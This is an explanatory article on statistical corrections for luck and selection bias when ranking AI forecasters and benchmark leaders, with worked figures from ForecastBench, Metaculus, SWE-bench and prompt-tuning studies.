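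White's test can be too strict when a board includes many bad forecasters. It treats them as if they were as good as the benchmark, although they had little chance of winning. Their scores are also noisier, because a forecaster's edge over the price varies more when its forecasts are further from the price. In the bootstrap, a weak model with a spread of 0.2 per question would often produce the highest average, while a good forecaster with a spread of 0.065 seldom would.

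Hansen's superior predictive ability test (2005) addresses both problems. It divides each entry's edge by its standard error, and it stops treating clearly worse entries as equal to the benchmark. With 400 questions, "clearly worse" means about 1.9 standard errors worse. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) notes that a method by Romano and Wolf extends this family of tests to identify every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best one.

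### How many mutual funds have no skill

Besides testing entries one by one, analysts can estimate how many have no edge. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) did this for mutual funds in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*. They measured each fund's alpha, the return after fees that its exposure to common market factors doesn't explain, and calculated a two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the true alpha was zero.

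A fund with zero alpha is equally likely to get any p-value between 0 and 1. Funds that are much better or worse than that mostly get p-values near 0, so nearly all the large p-values come from zero-alpha funds. The researchers therefore count the funds above some cutoff λ and extrapolate to the whole range:

share of zero-alpha funds = (share of funds with a p-value above λ) / (1 − λ)

In their illustration, 30% of funds have p-values above 0.6, which implies that 30% / 0.4 = 75% have zero alpha. At a 10% significance level, one in twenty of those, or 3.75% of all funds, will look significantly good by luck. If 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, skill accounts for the remaining 1.85%.

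For 2,076 American stock funds between 1975 and 2006, the method estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. The 0.6% was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argued that the method misses skill when records are short or noisy. A fund with modest skill often has a large p-value, so the method counts it as zero-alpha. In their simulations, it misclassified 65% of funds whose true alpha was plus or minus 2% a year. Adding more funds didn't help, because each fund's own record was too noisy. In a reply under the same title, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) reported that the figure fell to 32% with data up to 2018. They agreed that users should check whether the method suits their data, especially when samples are small.

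### ForecastBench's market questions

Dominus tested ForecastBench entries against the market price as of August 11, 2026. The published files contained 423,396 resolved market forecasts from 572 entries over 33 rounds, excluding forecasts that ForecastBench filled in for missing answers. Dominus kept the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions and were not reference or dummy models. For each, a bootstrap with 2,000 draws gave a 95% interval and a p-value for the average edge.

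| Test | Worse than the market | Better than the market |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, no correction | 437 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% false discovery rate | 442 | 0 |

Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) were the two entries that beat the market before correction. The next smallest p-value was 0.035.

None of these came close to passing. With 527 tests, an entry passing alone needs a p-value of 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would have been small enough only if 42 other entries had done about as well. To pass alone with the same standard error, Cassi would have needed an edge of about 0.033 instead of 0.022.

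The bootstrap was too coarse to detect a lone winner. With 2,000 draws, its smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so Benjamini–Hochberg could have found winners only if at least six entries had reached that value. A p-value of 0.004 clearly fails a Bonferroni test, and more draws would be very unlikely to change this, although Dominus concluded that the data could not support such a test.

The correction found five more losers than the uncorrected 95% intervals because its threshold was less strict. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so an entry counted as a loser only if its one-sided p-value was below 0.025. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold rises with the number of findings, and for 442 findings out of 527 it is 0.05 × 442/527 = 0.042. Five entries evidently had p-values between the two thresholds. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold never exceeds 0.05, so the correction can't find more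 losers than an uncorrected one-sided test at 5%. If about 90 entries truly matched the market, roughly four of the 442 findings would be false.

The mutual-fund method gives a similar result. The intervals of 88 entries included zero. Dividing by 0.95 suggests that about 93 entries, or 18%, had no edge in either direction, and around 2.3 of those should have looked significantly better than the market by luck. Two entries looked significantly better, so luck alone can account for that number. Dominus made nearly the same calculation and got 2.2.

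However, noisy records could hide real edges here too. An entry with a true edge of 0.010 and a standard error like Cassi's would have an interval above zero only about 20% of the time. Ten such entries would add two significant results on average, and a total of two would still be unsurprising. So no entry has a demonstrated edge, but a few may have a modest one.

### The score for copying the price

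Dominus also calculated what an entry would score by submitting the market price unchanged. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would get 70.93 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. One that copied the price on the day forecasts were due would get 72.26, because that price reflects ten more days of news. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the tournament board, 204 scored no higher than 70.93 and 239 scored no higher than 72.26.

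Some of the 442 losers may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. Dominus wrote that they scored worse than "the price they were handed", but the bootstrap compared them with the later price, which no prompt included. An entry that repeated the price in its prompt would trail the later price by about 0.0076 on average, and over thousands of questions it would probably count as a significant loser. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because tournament entries can have tools for looking up current prices.

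Many models would have scored higher by repeating the market price. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price scored 70.93.

A forecast that is less accurate than the market can contain information that the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tested this on 370,972 resolved ForecastBench forecasts by fitting the outcomes to the price alone and then to the price and a model's forecast together. After a correction for small samples, adding the model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. The same calculation for superforecasters gave about 9%, but used only one round. Submitted systems that did their own research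 did slightly better than plain models, though the paper calls that signal fragile. The paper mostly covers the same questions as Dominus's analysis, so it is not independent confirmation, and it was written by people who build forecasting systems.

Dominus's analysis is a forum post by one author, but anyone can rerun it because it links the code and uses public data. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published score from the raw files, getting 75.58 against the leaderboard's 75.6. Allowing for related questions would widen the intervals, so there would be fewer losers and still no winners.

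### Did anyone name the two leaders in advance?

Dominus reported uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had named both before the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi in its July post on parity, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* had discussed the superforecasters in reply. The argument is that if these two were not chosen for their bootstrap results, their p-values need no correction for the other 525 entries.

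This argument fails for Cassi because the institute named it for its high scores on questions that had resolved by July, and the August test counted those questions again. Cassi's luck on them helped it both get named and pass the test. According to a footnote in the July post, an anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, so Cassi was not the only candidate. Questions that resolved after the post could have provided a fair test, but Dominus did not analyze them separately.

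Correcting Cassi's result for all 527 entries would be too harsh, because hundreds of them were too weak to lead the board by luck. About 90 were not significantly worse than the market. If 90 independent entries all matched the market, the chance that at least one would get a p-value of 0.004 or lower is 1 − 0.996⁹⁰, or 30%. The chance would be lower if their forecasts were similar. With a Bonferroni correction, Cassi's result would be significant if it had at most 11 serious rivals, and it probably had more. Cassi may well beat the market, but the evidence is weak, and selection has probably inflated its measured edge.

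The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 needs no correction for the number of AI entries tested, because ForecastBench's researchers chose them as the human baseline before anyone knew the answers. It is still only moderate evidence, since it rests on 57 questions, some of which are probably related.

### Which design choices help a bot?

The same problem arises when researchers look for traits that successful forecasters share. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus surveyed bot makers and compared 33 traits with the bots' average scores. To limit the effect of luck, it included only the 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 scored questions.

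Four traits had p-values below 0.05, when luck alone would produce between one and two:

| Trait | Correlation with score | p-value | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | 0.42 | 0.007 | 0.238 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | 0.34 | 0.031 | 0.323 |
| Scraped web pages | 0.33 | 0.032 | 0.323 |
| More hours of development | 0.32 | 0.039 | 0.323 |

Metaculus required a q-value below 0.05, so it declared none of the traits significant. With a q-value of 0.323, it could have expected about a third of such findings to be false if it had accepted all four. That would be too many for a firm conclusion but might be acceptable for choosing what to test next.

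Twelve of the 33 p-values are above 0.5, so by the mutual-fund method, an estimated 24 or so traits have no link with the score and about nine have some. This estimate is very rough with so few traits, and the data are also compatible with no links at all. Several traits overlap, such as using GPT-5.4 and using any flagship GPT-5 model. Metaculus also warns that many of the links may have other causes. For example, teams that spend more hours on their bots may also pay for better models.

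With 42 bots and 33 traits, a trait would need a correlation of about 0.47 to pass a Bonferroni correction. If Metaculus tested only these four traits on 42 bots from a new season, a correlation of about 0.38 would be enough.

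## By how much is a winner's score inflated?

The formula s × m(N) gives the average inflation when all N entries are equally good, but a real leaderboard has one particular winner and rivals of unequal skill. Statisticians have several ways to correct that winner's score, each using different information, such as the spread of the scores, the gap to the runner-up, or how the ranking changes when the questions change.

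### Moving scores toward the group average

Shrinkage moves every measured score toward the average of its group, and moves it further when the scores are noisy. If true skill follows a bell curve, the best estimate of an entry's true edge is:

estimated true edge = group average + h² × (measured edge − group average)

h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true skill. In the earlier example of 50 variants on 400 questions, the standard error was 0.00325. If the standard deviation of true skill is also 0.00325, h² is one half. A winner with a measured edge of 0.010, in a group whose average edge is zero, then has an estimated true edge of half that, or 0.005.

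The number of entries doesn't appear in this formula. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains that the scores determine who wins, so someone who has used the scores and knows how skill varies within the group learns nothing more from hearing which entry came first. A larger field still inflates the winner's score more on average, because its top score tends to be higher and the formula shrinks higher scores by more.

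The formula requires the variance of true skill, which empirical Bayes methods estimate from the leaderboard itself. The variance of the measured scores is the variance of true skill plus the squared standard error, so subtracting the squared standard error gives the variance of true skill.

Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, drops the assumption that skill follows a bell curve:

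estimated true edge = measured edge + s² × (slope of ln f at the measured edge)

Here f is the curve showing how common each measured edge is, and s is the standard error. Near the top of a leaderboard, higher scores are rarer, so the logarithm of f has a negative slope and the estimate is lower than the measured edge. Suppose measured edges of 0.011 are half as common as edges of 0.009. The logarithm of f then falls by 0.69 over 0.002, a slope of about −347. With a standard error of 0.00325, a measured edge of 0.010 shrinks by 0.0037 to 0.0063. If f is a bell curve, Tweedie's formula reduces to the simpler one above.

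Tweedie's formula depends on a slope that is hardest to estimate near the winner's score, because few entries score near the top. Assuming a bell curve avoids this problem but can give badly wrong results. Andrews and colleagues tested the usual empirical Bayes method on simulated data about which American neighborhoods help children earn more as adults. The method reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it, and in some metropolitan areas its intervals contained the true value as little as 1% of the time.

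### Using the gap to the runner-up

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that makes no assumption about how skill varies. It treats the winner's measured score as a draw from a bell curve centered on the winner's true skill, with everything below the runner-up's score cut off because a lower score would not have won. The estimate of true skill is the center that puts the winner's actual score at the median of the cut-off curve. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true skills are.

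If a winner has a measured edge of 0.010, a standard error of 0.00325 and luck independent of its rivals', its corrected edge depends on the runner-up's measured edge. If the runner-up's is 0.005, the winner's corrected edge is 0.0097, because a winner that far ahead probably didn't need luck to finish first. If the runner-up's is 0.009, the winner's corrected edge is only 0.0034.

This correction becomes very uncertain when the top scores are close. A winner just above the cutoff may have a true skill slightly or far below its score, and the data can't distinguish the two. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid version for most purposes. It first calculates a wide interval that contains the winner's true skill with 99.5% probability, then applies the same correction assuming the true skill lies inside that interval.

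They applied both versions to the neighborhood data, averaging over the top-scoring neighborhoods in 50 metropolitan areas. The gain is in children's adult income, in percentile points:

| Method | Estimated gain | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Cutoff at the runner-up only | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid correction removed about a sixth of the apparent gain and made the interval three times as wide.

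The correction can also make almost no difference. In the 1980s, researchers tested a job-training program called JOBSTART at 13 American sites. Over two years, participants in San Jose earned about $6,500 more than a control group, while the other sites showed little benefit. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose approach at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. San Jose's lead over the other original sites was so large that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, even though in simulations based on the 13 sites, the best site looked nearly $2,000 better than it was. Andrews and colleagues concluded that something besides selection caused the later failure.

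By contrast, in a 2019 version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues corrected the result of the best-performing treatment in an experiment on charitable giving, and the corrected estimate fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval.

### Resampling the whole leaderboard

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate inflation by rerunning the contest on random samples of its own questions. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, works as follows:

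1. Make a table of scores with one row for each of the N questions and one column for each entry.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it. The default m is N^0.9, so a test with 500 questions gives 268 draws.
3. Rank the entries on the drawn rows and find the winner.
4. Take that winner's score on the drawn rows and subtract its score on the full table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and average the differences.
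6. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the score of the leaderboard's actual winner.

Step 4 treats scores in the full table as true skill, so it measures how much luck raised the winner's score in each resample. Step 6 scales this estimate down because scores from a smaller set of questions are noisier than scores from the full set. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

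An ordinary bootstrap draws N rows, which underestimates inflation when entries are close. Suppose two models are equally good and one leads by two points through luck. The bootstrap treats that lead as real, so the lucky model wins most of the resamples and the result looks less random than it was. Drawing fewer rows makes the scores vary more between resamples, so the accidental lead matters less.

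Drawing fewer rows makes the method overcorrect more when the lead is real. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model nearly always won, so the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 percentage points. The method subtracted 0.18 points, and 0.82 with 41 rows per draw. When the true rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was too high by 1.23 points on average, and the default correction reduced this to 0.22.

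They also compared several corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards, each with 173 models and based on a real coding benchmark. Before correction, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average.

| Correction | Remaining average inflation (points) | Typical error of the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
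| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated random halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes did poorly here, probably because Xu and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to all 173 models. A board that includes many weak models has a wide spread of skill, so the method attributes most of the winner's lead to skill, even if the top ten are nearly tied. The same problem would arise on ForecastBench, which includes weak models from 2023, unless the analyst first excluded the weak entries.

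The last column of the table improves much less than the middle one. A correction can remove the average effect of selection, but it doesn't show whether a particular winner was more or less lucky than the average winner.

### What the correction found on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied their method to 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and answer quality. They publish the results as a report called RULER, which also shows how uncertain each model's rank is. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. Five of them show the range:

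| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections. One of them, Tau2 Airline, has just seven models, so its large correction comes from the small number of tasks.

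Two systems tied for first on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, so their correction for selection bias is the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, which makes them weak evidence that the new leader was a better system.

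These figures depend on the number of rows per draw. Of the six settings tested, the default was the largest and gave the smallest correction on every benchmark. With the smallest setting, the first-place correction on SWE-bench Verified was 1.91 points, compared with 1.12 at the default. Xu and colleagues chose the default before looking at the results.

To check the method on real data, they split each benchmark's tasks into random halves, ranked the models on one half, and compared the winner's corrected score with its score on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than the corrections on the full benchmarks, partly because halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large. The improvement varied by benchmark. After correction, the winner's score was still 3.22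 points too high on LiveBench instruction following and 1.59 points too low on Tau2 Airline.

The simple formula overstates the inflation on SWE-bench Verified. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the multiplier for 173 entries is about 2.7, so the formula gives 4.9 points of inflation for 173 equal and independent models. The estimate of 1.12 points is less than a quarter of that, because most of the 173 models had little chance of winning and the leaders tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

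The correction covers only luck in which tasks a benchmark includes. It treats each model's answers as fixed, so it misses the luck in a single run of a model. It also can't account for variants that a company tried but never submitted.

### How often the winner is really the best

Resampling also shows that another system could easily have won. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues calculated the range of ranks that covers at least 80% of each model's results, then grouped models whose ranges share a common rank, which gives the top tier of 13 models. With 99% ranges, the tier grows to 29 models. Resampling whole software projects instead of single tasks shrinks the 80% tier to four.

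*The Leaderboard Lottery*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how often the top-ranked model is truly the best by drawing new sets of prompts from data modeled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The study therefore recommends publishing a set of plausible winners. The procedure, known as multiple comparisons with the best, measures how far each model trails its strongest rival on the same prompts. A bootstrap estimates how large a gap luck could produce, and the set keeps every model whose gap is within that range. The set contains the truly best model at least 95% of the time. On the study's six benchmarks, these sets held between 8 and 35 models.

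With enough data, the set of models that could be the best can shrink to one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applied a related method to Chatbot Arena votes and could identify a single best model by the board's usual score. The method often gave smaller sets than a correction that adjusts equally for every model.

### An estimate for ForecastBench

None of these benchmarks tests forecasting, and there seems to be no published estimate of the winner's inflation on ForecastBench or FutureEval. Dominus tested which ForecastBench entries beat the market price but did not estimate how much luck added to the winner's edge. The figures in that analysis are enough to roughly calculate this.

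Cassi AI's system had a measured edge of 0.0220 over the market, with a standard error of about 0.0089. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 90 were not significantly worse than the market. Suppose each of those 90 entries only matches the market, their scores are all as noisy as Cassi's, and their luck is independent. The multiplier for 90 entries is 2.47, so the best of them would show an average edge of 2.47 × 0.0089 = 0.022. That equals Cassi's measured edge, so luck could account for all of it.

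If the edges of any two entries correlate at 0.5, the square-root factor reduces the inflation to about 0.016. That leaves Cassi with an edge of about 0.006. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of entries:

| Serious competitors | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0137 | 0.0097 |
| 30 | 0.0182 | 0.0128 |
| 90 | 0.0220 | 0.0155 |
| 527 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best language models' overall scores improved by 0.015 in a year. This suggests that the inflation in a winner's market score could be as large as a year of progress, although the estimate doesn't cover the market edge.

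The figure of 90 competitors is a convenient assumption. It includes the superforecasters and some entries with too few resolved questions to distinguish even a poor forecaster from the market. It leaves out every variant that teams scored privately. The assumption that all entries are equally noisy is also wrong. Some have thousands of resolved market questions, and with 3,076 questions and a per-question spread of 0.065, the standard error is only 0.0012. Entries that stay close to the market price also have little noise, and Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the price. Entries with so little noise could hardly reach an edge of 0.022 by luck, so the effective number of competitors is probably well below 90.

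Shrinkage gives a different estimate because it allows some entries to be better than others. Suppose the true edges of the serious competitors follow a bell curve centered on zero. If their spread is 0.005, h² is 0.24 and Cassi's estimated true edge is 0.005, with a 95% range of about −0.003 to 0.014. If their spread is 0.010, h² is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.012, with a 95% range of about −0.001 to 0.025.

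The leaderboard's highest measured edge, 0.022, weakly favors the smaller estimate of the true spread. If 90 independent entries had a true spread of 0.010 and were as noisy as Cassi, the highest measured edge would average about 0.033, with only about a 1% chance of being 0.022 or lower. With a spread of 0.005, it would average 0.025, and the chance would be 24%. The argument weakens if many of the 90 entries have less noise than Cassi or if their average true edge is below zero.

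The average true edge is probably below zero, because most entries on the board lose to the market. If the average across the 90 entries is −0.005, the estimate for Cassi falls to 0.0015 if the spread is 0.005, and to 0.010 if the spread is 0.010. All of these estimates also assume that Cassi has the highest measured edge, that its errors are normally distributed and that its questions are unrelated.

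The runner-up correction avoids the choice of 90 and the assumption of equal noise, but it requires the runner-up's edge, which Dominus didn't report. If the runner-up's luck is independent of Cassi's, Cassi's corrected edge would be 0.020 for a runner-up edge of 0.012, and −0.004, slightly worse than the market, for a runner-up edge of 0.020.

Estimates from ForecastBench's public files, which contain the individual forecasts, market prices and outcomes, could replace most of these assumptions. An analyst could estimate each entry's noise and the correlations between entries, then run the m-out-of-N bootstrap to estimate the inflation directly. Because entries joined in different rounds, the analyst would have to run the bootstrap within single rounds or adapt it to handle missing data.

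Matching the files to the leaderboard would also take some work, because Dominus could match names for only 106 of the 273 rows.

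## What happens when a lab tunes its forecaster on resolved questions?

Most of the corrections so far assume that a team writes a list of variants and scores each one once. Labs rarely develop forecasters that way. Developers can score a variant only once on a live question, often months later, but they can test a thousand prompts in a day on a set of resolved questions. They can read a prompt's worst misses and write a better prompt within hours. Some of what they learn applies to forecasting in general and some only to those particular questions, but both raise the score on them.

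### Pastcasting

Paleka and colleagues call live questions the gold standard for testing a forecaster, but the answers can take months or years to arrive. Pastcasting avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved. In 2025, Wildman and colleagues at FutureSearch released Bench to the Future, a set of several hundred such questions. Each comes with tens of thousands of saved web pages, which the forecaster searches instead of the live web. A lab can therefore test every variant under the same conditions, as often as it likes.

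When trials are cheap, labs are tempted to run many of them on few questions. FutureSearch pays roughly one dollar per graded answer. At that price, $100,000 buys 50 trials on all 1,907 of its questions or nearly 1,000 trials on 100 of them. If the variants are equally good and independent, with the usual per-question spread of 0.065, luck inflates the winner's score by about 0.003 in the first case and 0.021 in the second.

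Tuning also makes leaked answers more harmful. If a prompt happens to steer the search tool towards articles published after the forecast date, it will score better, and the lab will keep it. Some leaks come from the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a question like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only have resolved by now if the answer is yes. A prompt that raises the probability for distant deadlines would therefore score better on resolved questions and worse on live ones. Testing on held-out questions from the same collection wouldn't expose the problem, because they have the same flaw.

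### Why counting trials fails

When a team writes 50 variants before scoring any of them, the number of trials is 50 and the formulas from the earlier sections apply. In an adaptive search, the team uses each result to decide what to try next.

Wilson ran a search of this kind at Metaculus in 2025. A program generated 25 forecasting prompts and scored them on 112 questions. It then had a language model rewrite or combine the five best, and repeated this until it had tested 100 prompts. For rewrites, the program also gave the model the reasoning behind the prompt's worst forecasts, so information about individual questions could pass into the next prompt.

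*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a trick that shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose 400 questions are all fair coin flips and the market's forecast is 50% on each, so nobody can expect to beat it. A lab creates 50 variants that answer each question with 56.5% or 43.5% at random. Each variant has a true edge of −0.004 with a standard error of 0.00325, and the best of them will have a measured edge of about 0.003.

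The lab then builds a 51st variant from the scores alone. On each question, the new variant takes a majority vote of the 50, reversing the votes of those that leaned the wrong way on more than half the questions. It picks the right side on about 61% of the coin flips and has a measured edge of 0.010, although its true edge is still −0.004. The inflation is 0.014, twice what the formula gives for 51 trials. With 400 random variants, the vote gets 79% of the flips right and the inflation is 0.037, four times the formula's figure. The deflated Sharpe ratio, calculated with 401 trials, would pass this worthless variant with a score of almost 1.

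The correction fails because it counts the variants the lab tried instead of those it could have ended up with. Suppose the lab learns only whether each variant beat the market. Fifty trials then have 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of results, and each sequence could lead to a different final variant. The ceiling on inflation given in the earlier section, √(2 ln N) standard errors, is 2.8 for a fixed list of 50 variants but 8.3 for 2⁵⁰.

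A lab that improves its prompts in good faith won't come near that ceiling, because a sensible edit changes forecasts on many questions in a similar way. But nobody can tell how close the lab comes from the number of trials alone.

### Limiting what a submitter learns

If the damage comes from what the lab learns about the questions, one remedy is to limit what it learns. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to do this. The lab studies one set of questions freely but can query a second set only through a program.

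Suppose a variant has an edge of 0.012 on the open questions and the program's threshold is 0.005. If the variant's edge on the guarded questions is 0.010, the program returns 0.012, which the lab already knew. If it is 0.003, the gap exceeds the threshold and the program returns 0.003 with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold. The lab gets new numbers from the holdout only when it has overfitted, and after a set number of such answers it has to replace the holdout. Dwork and co-authors tried this on data with random labels, where no classifier could do better than guessing. When they reused an ordinary holdout, a classifier appeared more than 60% accurate, while their method correctly put it at about 50%.

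Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, which have a leaderboard but no open set to compare with. The Ladder reports a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a fixed step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.003 and a previous best of 0.006, submissions with edges of 0.008 and −0.020 both get a score of 0.006. The voting trick fails because the lab can no longer see which of its random variants did slightly better.

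The Ladder works by reducing the number of possible sequences of results. If a team's score can climb at most five steps, 100 submissions can produce about 97 million sequences. That puts the ceiling at 6.1 standard errors. The ceiling would be 11.8 if the team learned after every submission whether it had beaten the market.

Both methods fit forecasting imperfectly. Their guarantees assume independent questions, and the Ladder's error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes eight times as many. A developer who writes a prompt in 2026 for questions about 2025 also knows many of the outcomes from the news, and no program can guard against that.

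### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ask what a lab should report once its search is over. They argue that the relevant quantity is the performance of the whole tune-then-deploy procedure. This is the average score on new questions of whatever variant the search returns, taken over the development questions the lab might have had and the randomness of the search. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

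1. Run the search on development questions, then freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it randomly in half.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give higher weights to those that score better.
4. Score them on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

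A bootstrap over questions then gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in step 3. SIREN uses weights instead of picking the top scorer because a few questions can flip the choice when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations of such ties, 95% intervals based on the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, while those based on weights contained it at least 93.7% of the time.

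SIREN estimates a narrower quantity than the one Zhang and colleagues define. It treats the finished search and the frozen shortlist as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the lab ran the search again.

They tested it on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with eleven language models and four search budgets. One search method tried prompts at random and the other used DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each reported score and a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule.

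| Questions and search method | Best score on the whole pool | Choose on one half, score on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | −0.20 |

Most of the gap in the first column is probably not luck. With the published settings, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the weighted rule is close to deploying a random candidate from the shortlist. The best candidate should beat a nearly random pick even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new questions, the average errors were almost the same, 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

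The best score did well in that comparison partly because the scoring questions were separate from those used in the search. A lab that reports its best score on the questions it tuned on doesn't have that protection. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work.

### How published forecasters were tuned

Many forecasting systems end with a calibration step, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The most common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies the result by a coefficient, and can also add a constant. With a coefficient of 1.73 and no constant, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and one of 85% becomes 95%. Fitting the coefficient on the test questions is a form of tuning on the test set.

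*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm, that averages ten forecasts per question and applies a correction. To avoid overfitting, the team took the correction's coefficient, √3 (about 1.73), from earlier research, although 2.27 would have scored better on their benchmark. On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the correction improved the average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). When they fitted the coefficient on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which is a little over half of that improvement.

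Alur and colleagues did use the test questions for other choices. They compared three ways of averaging, three kinds of supervising agent and four calibration methods on the same 498 questions they used for their headline result. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were few options and most of them reworked the same forecasts. Their second ForecastBench result, on 602 questions, is only a weak check. It includes scores from superforecasters, who answered only the July 2024 round, so the two sets probably share most of their questions.

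There is little evidence from questions that were unresolved when the system made its forecasts. On 64 markets that were still open at that point, it scored 0.1002 against 0.1111 for the market price. With a per-question spread of 0.065, the standard error of that 0.011 difference is about 0.008, and Alur and colleagues agree that they can't distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

In another case, a calibration step called Platt scaling moved a system from behind the human crowd to ahead of it. According to Metaculus, which summarized the research in May 2026, Phan and colleagues' system scored 0.0999 on 177 resolved questions before the scaling and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Metaculus doesn't report which questions Phan and colleagues used to fit the scaling. Danny Halawi, a forecasting researcher, found that the result didn't hold on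 a different set of questions. Overfitting could explain that, but so could leaked answers, since the system's searches may have returned articles from after the forecast date.

Wilson's prompt search shows that even a proper holdout can leave a forecaster's skill uncertain. Wilson tested the best prompts on 230 questions that the search hadn't used. The questions were still open, so Wilson gave each forecast the score it would be expected to earn if the Metaculus community's probability were correct. Higher scores were better, and the maximum was 38.8.

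| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt from the search | Second-best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

For two of the three models, the prompt that won on the 112 search questions did worse than the runner-up on new questions. For GPT-4.1 the improvement looked real, but in the fall 2025 live tournament the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the standard one 4.71, over about 350 questions each. The gap may be noise, because a Metaculus bot's average for a season typically has a margin of about ±4 points. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, ahead of some bots with newer models.

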